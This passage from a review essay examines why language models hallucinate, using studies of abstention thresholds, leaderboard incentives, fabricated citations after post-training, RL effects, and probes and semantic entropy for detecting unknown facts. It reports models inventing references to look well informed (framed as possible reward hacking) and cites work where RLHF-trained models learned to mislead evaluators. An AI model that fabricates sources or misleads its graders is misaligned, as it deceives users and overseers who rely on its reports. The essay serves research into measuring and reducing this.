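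With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon gave them a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

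If a benchmark had reported only the abstention rate, the 91% would have looked like caution. When the models had to answer, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so the extra line must have suppressed many correct answers, though some of those were probably lucky guesses.

Larger models respond more to stated confidence thresholds, but not precisely. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the instructions set a threshold of only 10%. In its "penalty-blind" study, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models about penalties as high as 100 points for a wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 99%.

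A model that perfectly follows stated thresholds could still guess too much in ordinary use, where people rarely state them. Kalai and colleagues concede this and say that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. A developer could also train a model to be careful when a scoring rule is stated and to guess otherwise. That model would get full credit under open rubrics, so they need to be combined with tests that don't state a scoring rule.

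### Whether leaderboards cause guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that leaderboards encourage guessing but don't test this experimentally. Their case study shows how different scores would rate a method, not that any developer rejected a method because of its score. OpenAI itself says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A direct test would train the same model twice, choosing methods and checkpoints once by accuracy and once by a score that penalises errors, and then compare how often the two models make false claims.

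Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, separates three decisions that the argument about accuracy grading tends to treat as one: what to reward in training, which model to release, and how a product should behave. The link between accuracy grading and guessing is most direct when developers use benchmark problems for reinforcement learning. Suppose a model samples eight answers to a mathematics problem under GRPO, and one is a lucky guess, three are wrong and four are "I don't know". With accuracy as the reward, the guess gets a positive advantage, and the abstentions get the same negative advantage as the wrong answers. A reward that copies a leaderboard's scoring is enough to produce this effect, even without a leaderboard. Experiments with post-trained models are needed to determine how far it spreads to factual questions.

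The pressure to guess is weaker when developers use a benchmark only to choose between finished models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have similar accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but GPT-5.5 gives far more wrong answers. Both companies compete on much the same leaderboards, so those leaderboards can't fully determine how often a model guesses.

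Commercial pressure may matter as much as benchmark scoring. In the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing accepts the mathematics but worries that a confidence threshold would make chatbots worse to use. Xing says that users want confident answers to any question, and that working out whether to answer takes more computation than guessing. If he is right, companies would have reasons to prefer guessing even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

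The case study partly supports Xing's point about computing costs, since the consistency check needs two answers and a comparison. But GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions without that check, and OpenAI says being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. Xing's claim about users is harder to assess, because people may well dislike a chatbot that often declines to answer, but they also dislike learning later that an answer was false.

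Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Incentives or Ontology?* They argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, because it continues text according to statistical patterns and has no internal way to detect unsupported claims. Better incentives might reduce guessing, but in their view the model could never determine when to abstain. They favour an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks those that fail, and they report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

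The SimpleQA figures count against the strong form of this claim. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only about 9% of those it answered only when forced to, so its abstentions were far from random. To abstain this selectively, the model needs only some internal signal related to whether its answers are correct, not an understanding of truth. An external checker may still be more reliable, but only for facts its database covers.

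Ackermann and Emanuilov also treat the incentive argument as a complete explanation of hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues use it only to explain why false claims persist after pretraining.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list scoring as one of four causes of hallucination but argue that some hallucination is unavoidable whatever the incentives. Like Xu and colleagues, they rely partly on problems that no program can solve. One of their proofs covers only models that answer yes or no, so it does not cover models that can decline to answer.

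### How scoring has changed

Some benchmarks now penalise errors or credit abstentions. Kalai and colleagues cite a net score in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, and AA-Omniscience has used one since its launch in 2025. According to Ravikumar, only 3 of the first 36 models scored above zero on that index. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a newer and generally harder set of questions. We would expect this improvement if developers respond to scores, but newer models also know more, so we can't tell how much of it is due to the scoring.

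Artificial Analysis still scores several of its other tests, including a multilingual version of MMLU and the instruction-following test IFBench, by the share of correct first attempts, so declining to answer earns nothing. Ravikumar wants the main leaderboards to separate correct, wrong and declined answers and to report calibration alongside accuracy. He limits the proposal to questions with discrete answers and considers it necessary but not sufficient.

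Giving credit for abstention also requires deciding what counts as abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether models that carry out tasks with software tools hold back when they should. A model gets credit for refusing, asking for clarification or pointing out the problem, but not for silently doing nothing, because silence gives the user nothing to act on. Models silently did nothing in 17.8% of the runs in which they should have held back. Giving full credit for these runs would raise Kimi K2.5's overall score by 24 points and noticeably change the ranking of the 17 models, while half credit would barely change the ranking.

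## Whether post-training makes models fabricate more

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a source and it invents a journal article. The model may have failed to recall a suitable article and written a plausible substitute. Or post-training may have rewarded answers that look well informed, and an invented reference looks real to anyone who doesn't check it.

If models fabricate only because they fail to recall facts, fabrication should depend on how obscure the facts are, and larger models and search tools should remove most of it. It should also be about as common before post-training as after, since post-training adds little knowledge. If training has rewarded models for appearing informed, fabrication should rise with post-training even when the model's knowledge stays the same, and it should rise most when a prompt asks for signs of expertise, such as sources.

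Both causes can operate together, because rewarding a model for looking informed does little harm when it can recall the right fact. The most useful evidence therefore comes from comparing the same model before and after post-training.

### Citations before and after post-training

Naboulsi (2026) made this comparison in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and registered the hypotheses and analyses before querying any model. The test has 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known works or cases, 100 are about real but obscure ones (cited between 2 and 49 times), and 100 are about works that don't exist, so any citation a model gives for them is false.

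Naboulsi put the questions to twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three families of open models: Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Each family has a base model and versions saved after SFT, after DPO and at the end of post-training. Each question was asked with four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. Software looked up every citation in databases, and a language model with web search judged those that the databases couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was false, so answers without citations didn't count as fabricated.

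On the obscure questions, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, these estimates became 8.1% and 44.8%.

Most of the increase in fabrication came early in post-training. The odds of fabrication were 10 times as high as in the base models after SFT and 17 times as high after DPO, and they stayed at 17 times in the final versions. For the two Tülu 3 families, the final stage is reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, so that stage had little effect here. We would expect the early rise if imitating answers full of unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up, but the study doesn't isolate that cause.

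The base models' low figure is at least partly due to how rarely they gave citations. Post-training raised the share of answers containing a citation from 5% to 76% for OLMo 2 and from about 20% to over 80% for the Tülu 3 families, but many of the post-trained models' references were false. The results don't show that base models' references are more accurate when they do give them.

Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on obscure questions, where a real answer exists but the model probably can't recall it. This prediction failed. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so not finding one meant little. With fifteen, the chance was 83% (69% under the stricter threshold that allows for testing several hypotheses), and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Per stage of training, the odds of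 fabrication grew about 7% less on obscure questions than on well-known ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% less to 1% more. Post-training seems to have made the models cite more in general, rather than fabricate more on obscure questions in particular.

### The effect of asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt while keeping the model the same. One prompt asked only the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations.

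| Models | Fabricated answers, plain question | Fabricated answers, citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (12-checkpoint analysis) | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained (12-checkpoint analysis) | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base (15-checkpoint analysis) | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained (15-checkpoint analysis) | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

Relative to base models, the request thus raised fabrication in post-trained models by 47.8 points on twelve checkpoints and 41.5 on fifteen. The drop in base models is less reliable than the rise in post-trained ones. The three original base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, but the fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48% to 72%, much like the post-trained models, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

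A request for citations could also increase fabrication by making answers longer, which leaves more room for mistakes. To check this, Naboulsi used a prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Post-trained models' fabrication rate was 28 percentage points lower with this prompt than with the request for citations, so length explains only a small part of the effect.

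The number of citations explains more of the difference between base and post-trained models. If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being false, an answer with one citation has a 40% chance of containing a false one, and an answer with two has a 64% chance. Holding the number of citations constant reduced the odds ratio between base and post-trained models from 6.75 to 2.28 on fifteen checkpoints. The adjustment doesn't cleanly separate the two effects, because the request also changes how many citations a model gives.

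A fourth prompt included the statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. With this prompt, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32% across the twelve checkpoints. Failed recall alone can't explain this drop, because the models' knowledge hadn't changed.

But this doesn't prove that a reward caused the fabrication. Naboulsi points out that ordinary instruction-following could produce the same results. If a user asks for two sources and the model can't recall any, inventing them is the only way to do what the user asked. A model trained to follow instructions might do this even if no one rewarded an invented reference. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards, and Naboulsi didn't change any reward.

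The percentages are also uncertain. Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to check the automatic judgements. In a sample of 150, the automatic system caught 78% of the false citations, and 78% of the citations it flagged were false. The judging model also became more likely to call citations false partway through the study. The figures above include a correction for false citations that the database lookup had accepted. Without this correction, the gaps of 47.8 and 41.5 points shrink to 33.5 and 28.9, which are still large. The study included no closed commercial models.

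### Whether preference rewards favour fabrication

Preference optimisation would encourage fabrication if the people or programs comparing answers favoured those that looked better sourced. To test whether a careless judge would do this, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, how plausible the author names looked, and how plausible the publications looked. The preference model had no information about whether the cited works existed. It preferred the final OLMo 2 model's answer to the base model's in 86% of 3,600 pairs.

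Nearly all of this preference came from the number of citations. Among the 904 pairs with equal citation counts, it fell to 52%, and 856 of those pairs were ties. So a judge that counts sources without checking them would favour the models that fabricate more, but there is no sign that convincing detail adds to the effect.

This is weak evidence about actual training. Naboulsi built the preference model from Tülu 3 answers, half of which came from post-trained checkpoints, and didn't examine a reward model that any developer had used. Most of the rise in fabrication also came before DPO, which suggests that preferences played a limited role. Naboulsi cites a more direct experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained with human feedback learned to mislead evaluators although no one had trained them to. That experiment supports the general worry but doesn't measure invented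 references.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, rewarding answers that a program confirms are correct. This training may also affect how a model answers questions about obscure chemists or court cases, even though the training problems don't involve them.

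In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, including 600 word problems with no solution and 1,032 factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?"

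Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or less after training. On the factual questions, the trained models declined between 1% and 16%. The relative drop was large, but the models had seldom declined even before training. The test counted a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in its answer box, so an answer that explained in other words what information was missing would not count.

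As with other grading by accuracy, a guess can score above 0 under this reward and a refusal can't, so training on solvable problems makes refusals rarer. Every response to an unanswerable problem would score 0, so the reward wouldn't favour any of them. The models in this experiment never saw unanswerable problems in ordinary training, so they must have stopped declining them by generalising from solvable ones.

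Shi and colleagues tested a remedy that follows from this. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned 1. (When they checked a sample of the versions that o3-mini had written, about 13% were faulty.)

| Model | Unanswerable factual questions declined, ordinary training | Same, with 10% unanswerable problems | Accuracy on school mathematics, ordinary training → with 10% |
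|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% | 80% → 80% |

Accuracy fell more on a set of 40 competition problems, by 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models. The experiment doesn't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. No one can answer a question about where all aliens live, whereas a question about a little-known chemist's birthday has an answer that the model may or may not have learned. The tests also included no answerable factual questions, so a model could get 99% by declining nearly every factual question.

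Other experiments have also found a loss of abstention. Ravikumar cites a benchmark of 20 datasets by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24% across two pairs of models. He also cites Yin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call unavailable software tools, even though the training involved no tools. But the same problem appeared when they used only a prompt to switch on reasoning, so the reward can't be its only cause.

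### Reasoning models on factual questions

Concern about reasoning models grew in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published test results for o3 and o4-mini. One test, PersonQA, asks for publicly available facts about people. The last column is calculated on the assumption that both published rates are shares of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | *37%* |
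| o3 | 59% | 33% | *8%* |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | *16%* |

The hallucination rate doubled from o1 to o3, but o3 also got more questions right. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted about 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI also observed that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and said that explaining the results would take more research. It attributed o4-mini's poor result to smaller models knowing less. These figures don't show how reinforcement learning affects a model that has had none, because o1 was already a reasoning model trained with it.

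*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 released reasoning models with non-reasoning versions. It grouped the models by how developers trained them to reason and measured accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

| Training for reasoning | Models | Change on SimpleQA, in points | Change on TriviaQA, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
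| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. DeepSeek-R1, which had both stages, answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, answered 15.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for its base model.

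But accuracy is a poor measure of fabrication, because it also counts abstentions and unfinished answers as failures. In one of their examples, a model kept repeating an invented line of television dialogue and never gave a valid answer. They found this kind of repetition in 18% of the wrong SimpleQA answers from DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning only, and in 6% of those from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which went through both stages. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore reflects broken reasoning rather than a greater tendency to state falsehoods.

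The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of training. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which measures the effect of reasoning while answering. Other pairs differed in data and developer as well as training stage. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to train models themselves, under controlled conditions, for a proper test.

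They do provide some evidence on calibration. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, took the share of repeated answers as the model's confidence, and computed the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.16 for DeepMath-Zero, which is 0.04 more than for its base model, and 0.12 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which is 0.03 less than for its base model. They also claim that incomplete training erases information about uncertainty inside the model, but nine of the ten probe accuracies they report as evidence are identical to the TriviaQA accuracies they report elsewhere. That may be a mistake in the table, so the claim needs checking.

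Other results conflict with the idea that SFT before reinforcement learning prevents the problem. Li and Ng (2025) found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after SFT, which the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) contrasts with Yao and colleagues' conclusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that reasoning models can hallucinate more than other models on simple tasks that need little reasoning.

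### Errors within long reasoning

Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing a false fact, about 39% of 50-step chains will contain at least one. A model can correct an error, but it predicts each new step from everything it has already written, so an early mistake can make later ones more likely.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, tested how often a model gets a fact wrong because of the surrounding reasoning. They gave 2,500 problems to two versions of Qwen3 4B, one of them a reasoning model. For each wrong answer, a larger model found the faulty step. If the step contained a false fact, the larger model rewrote it as a separate question, and the small model answered that question without the earlier reasoning.

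In nearly 70% of hallucination cases, the model answered the separate question correctly. The reasoning model made very few errors from missing knowledge but still made many where it could answer the separate question. These are failures of recall that depend on context, and teaching the model more facts wouldn't necessarily fix them. The 70% is probably too high, because a lucky guess on the separate question counts as knowledge, and the result may not apply to models much larger than 4 billion parameters.

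A reward for the final answer can reinforce such errors, because if a chain contains a false step but still reaches the right answer, the whole chain gets a positive advantage and training makes the false step more likely. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng et al., 2026) found that rewarding only the outcome increased unsupported statements in the reasoning of small models. The models answered questions about a supplied text, so these were mostly intrinsic hallucinations, but the same mechanism could reinforce false facts recalled from memory.

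Reinforcement learning doesn't always make models fabricate more, however. When Hu and colleagues trained the Qwen3 4B base model with ordinary GRPO, its scores improved by 0.7 to 3.1 points on three hallucination benchmarks. Their training data included factual questions as well as mathematics, which may explain why their results differ from Shi and colleagues'.

### Newer reasoning models

The leading models of late 2026 also reason before answering, but they differ greatly in how often they guess. GPT-5.5 gave far more false answers than Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience, even though both ran at high reasoning settings. OpenAI's o4-mini almost never declined a SimpleQA question, while its later GPT-5-mini declined more than half. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't have to make it guess, and Ravikumar says that training for honesty has narrowed the gap in deployed models.

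Reinforcement learning for reasoning may still make these models guess more, and later training may then counteract this. Outsiders can't easily check, because they would need to test the same model before and after each stage, and developers of closed models release only the final version.

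## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

A training signal can teach a model to decline the right questions only if something in the model differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't. GPT-5-mini abstains selectively on SimpleQA, which suggests such a difference exists. Researchers have looked for it in the confidence a model reports, in how much its answers vary when someone repeats a question, and in its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

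### The knowledge boundary

The knowledge boundary is the line between questions a model can answer reliably from its parameters and those it cannot. One way to draw it is to sample many answers to a question $q$ from the model and let $p(q)$ be the share that are correct. The question is inside the boundary if $p(q)\ge t$ for a chosen threshold $t$.

Any line between what a model knows and does not know is somewhat arbitrary. A model may give a chemist's correct birthplace in three samples out of ten, which suggests that it has partly learned the fact but not well enough to be reliable. About 40% of the questions in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment fell between reliably known and unknown. The share of correct answers is also hard to measure. If the true rate is 30%, ten samples will still contain five or more correct answers about 15% of the time.

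Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were right instead of setting a threshold. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". This share can still mislead, because a model can sometimes guess correctly. A model that picks numbers at random when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four.

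The share also depends on how the user words the question. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested models on names with more than one meaning. The models chose the right meaning 85% of the time on average, but only 75% when the prompt gave little context. Models may therefore fail to apply facts they have learned.

### Asking the model for its confidence

Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "True" as a measure of its confidence. With no examples in the prompt, this probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, calibration improved, and the largest model's answers were much more likely to be right if it rated them above 50%. The model judged short answers better still when it saw five of its own answers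 to the same question before judging one of them.

The models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. This seriously limits their ability to catch confident errors, because whatever makes a model produce a false date probably also makes it judge that date to be correct.

In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. They measured the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The results for a model with 52 billion parameters show how much depends on the training questions:

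| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics (new in both cases) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration worsened more than ranking. After training on trivia alone, the model was mostly underconfident on new tasks, so a rule such as "answer only above 75% confidence" would have made it decline many questions it could answer. After the broader training, it became overconfident on school mathematics instead.

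A model's predictions of its own success could reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what that model has learned. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability but different training data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's.

Later experiments on other models were less encouraging. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the true-or-false method on six open models and five question sets, where it averaged an AUROC of 0.70. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various people, films, songs and cities. It leaned towards "yes" even for names it had got wrong on every question.

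Post-training can also distort a model's confidence without destroying the information that confidence carries. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening its probabilities by the same amount on three tests largely fixed this.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

A model with no stable answer to a question tends to give different answers when asked repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a model that sometimes named a drug's target correctly and sometimes got it wrong, despite identical instructions. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations.

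Counting different wordings would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers and grouped them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. In the simpler version of the method, if a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

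$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c .$$

Suppose the correct birthplace is Lyon.

| Ten sampled answers | Correct | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon ten times | 100% | 0 |
| Lyon three times, seven other towns once each | 30% | 1.97 |
| Lyon three times, Paris seven times | 30% | 0.61 |
| Paris ten times | 0% | 0 |

The measure easily separates the first two rows, but it can't distinguish the last row, a confident error, from reliable knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues say that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception. The falsehoods that Ravichander and colleagues traced to training data would often be of this kind.

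Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. A classifier trained on the models' activations averaged 0.69 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy has an advantage on new subjects because it needs no labelled examples. The comparison suggests that arbitrary errors made up a large share of these models' mistakes, although the models date from 2023.

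The grouping step can fail. For a question about when a television service launched, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The method put the two kinds of answer in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

For longer answers, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The resulting semantic entropy detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But the method needs several extra answers for every claim, so checking a long text takes a lot of computation. Hajji and colleagues found that semantic entropy is effective for extrinsic hallucinations but generally fails on intrinsic ones.

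Disagreement among a model's sampled answers is riskier to use as a signal in training than in testing. If a developer rewarded only low semantic entropy, a model could get the full reward by always giving the same wrong answer. Reinforcement learning already tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few answers, so disagreement could stop being useful for detecting errors while the reward kept rising.

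### Features that mark a name as familiar

Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of ignorance inside the model before it writes an answer. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

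For each feature, they took the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names on which it was active. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best ones worked for all four categories. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The "unknown" features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

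To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations $x$ at the name to $x+\alpha d$, where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as large as the activations, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

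Ferrando and colleagues found the features with autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the same features controlled refusal in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to produce a signal of familiarity, which fine-tuning then connects to refusal. If so, training methods may only need to strengthen the connection between refusal and information the model already has.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar names and determines whether the model answers or says it does not know. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, an online summary of the study, the model refuses by default, and a feature for known names suppresses the refusal. The same summary reports that the study's tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about 25% of prompts.

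This arrangement may explain some hallucinations. If a chemist's name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model never learned her birthday, it may make up a date. Lindsey and colleagues report that wrongly suppressing the refusal can cause hallucinations. Familiarity with a name is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues left out the hardest cases when they discarded the names in between.

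Some features partly separated right answers from wrong ones among questions the model didn't refuse. The best one in an earlier small Gemma chat model reached an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

### Using activations as a reward

Any of these signals could help score answers during reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes that read the model's activations. All seven authors work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, so they have a commercial interest in the method's success. Developers can also estimate the boundary from the groups of answers that a model samples during training.

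They had Gemma-3-12B-IT write about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as law, medicine and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted nearly 5 million claims from these answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found support for 65% and none for 23%, and left the rest undecided. Gemma also attempted to correct or retract the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded about 660,000 of these attempts. Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on the results, then used them in the following loop:

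1. The model writes an answer. One probe marks where each checkable claim starts and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If the estimate is at least 70%, a new prompt tells the model that a grader has flagged the claim. The model writes 32 responses, each of which can keep, correct or retract the claim.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model processes each response. A probe on its activations estimates the probability that the response resolves the error. Corrections and retractions have separate probes.
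4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with above-average rewards in their group more likely.

In one example, Gemma had written that the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The trained model retracted the claim by writing that it wasn't aware of such a decision in 2005. Gemini accepted the retraction because the decision dates from 2019.

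If $s$ is the probe's estimate, the rewards are roughly

$$r_{\text{correct}}=\mathrm{clip}(s,\,0.1,\,0.95),\qquad r_{\text{retract}}=0.65\,\mathrm{clip}(s-\lambda,\,0.1,\,0.95),$$

where "clip" keeps the value within the stated limits. Unreadable responses get −0.2, while responses that are too vague or that keep the claim get 0. The penalty $\lambda$ rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the responses, because withdrawing a claim is much easier than correcting it. Before training, Gemini accepted 69% of Gemma's retractions but only 15% of its corrections.

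The results during training show why the penalty was needed. By step 60, the model successfully retracted 50% of correctly flagged claims, up from 13%, but successfully corrected 3%, down from 4%. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

Probes that read the model's activations worked better than asking the model for a score. When the untrained model wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim, choosing among them with the probes resolved 34% of the errors, while choosing with Gemma's written scores from 1 to 10 resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the model hallucinate more.

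### What the 58% reduction includes

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 new prompts, but this figure depends on running the probes while the model answers. The system stops at each claim the probes flag, generates 32 responses, inserts the best one after the claim and lets the model continue. Without the probes running, the trained model makes 10% fewer false claims than the original.

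| Set-up | Probes running? | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | No | 10% |
| Original model, responses inserted | Yes | *31%* |
| Model after SFT on the probes' data, responses inserted | Yes | 39% |
| Trained model, responses not inserted | Yes | 31% |
| Trained model, one response per claim, inserted | Yes | *57%* |
| Trained model, best of 32 responses, inserted | Yes | 58% |

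The training alone reduced false claims from 17.5 to 15.8 per answer, out of about 63 claims, so a quarter were still false. The improvement is small but real, since the model made as many claims as before. After supervised fine-tuning, the model showed no improvement without the probes, which suggests that the gain came from reinforcement learning.

The 58% consists of these 10 points, 35 points from the effect of inserted responses on later text, and 13 points from resolving individual claims. Training accounts for only part of the 35 points. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's post about the paper, the same effect accounts for 25 points in the untrained model. A model apparently writes more carefully once its own answer contains "actually, let me check that".

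The probes missed 44% of the false claims. Of those they detected, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and failed to resolve 42%. Corrected and retracted claims stay in the text, so the user reads the false statement before its correction or retraction.

Inserting responses sometimes spoiled the whole answer. When a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case, the model corrected one detail, later wrote that it did not know the case at all, and then kept discussing it and retracting earlier statements. Prasad and colleagues saw this kind of failure in about 3% of answers.

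The test prompts covered biography, medicine, law and citations, all of which were also in the training data. The result therefore doesn't show how the probes perform on new subjects, where trained detectors have done poorly in other experiments.

### Cost and general capability

Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing rewards for the first 300 training steps at $3,818. Using Gemini with web search to grade the same 9.8 million responses would have cost at least $344,064, about 90 times as much. (Goodfire's post gives about $2,500 for all 360 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure for fewer steps.)

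The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the data for the probes. Gemini made about a million calls to check claims and another 660,000 to grade responses. If each call cost as much as one search at the price Prasad and colleagues used, the labels cost roughly $60,000, and the saving on this one run was closer to fivefold. The saving would grow if later runs reused the probes.

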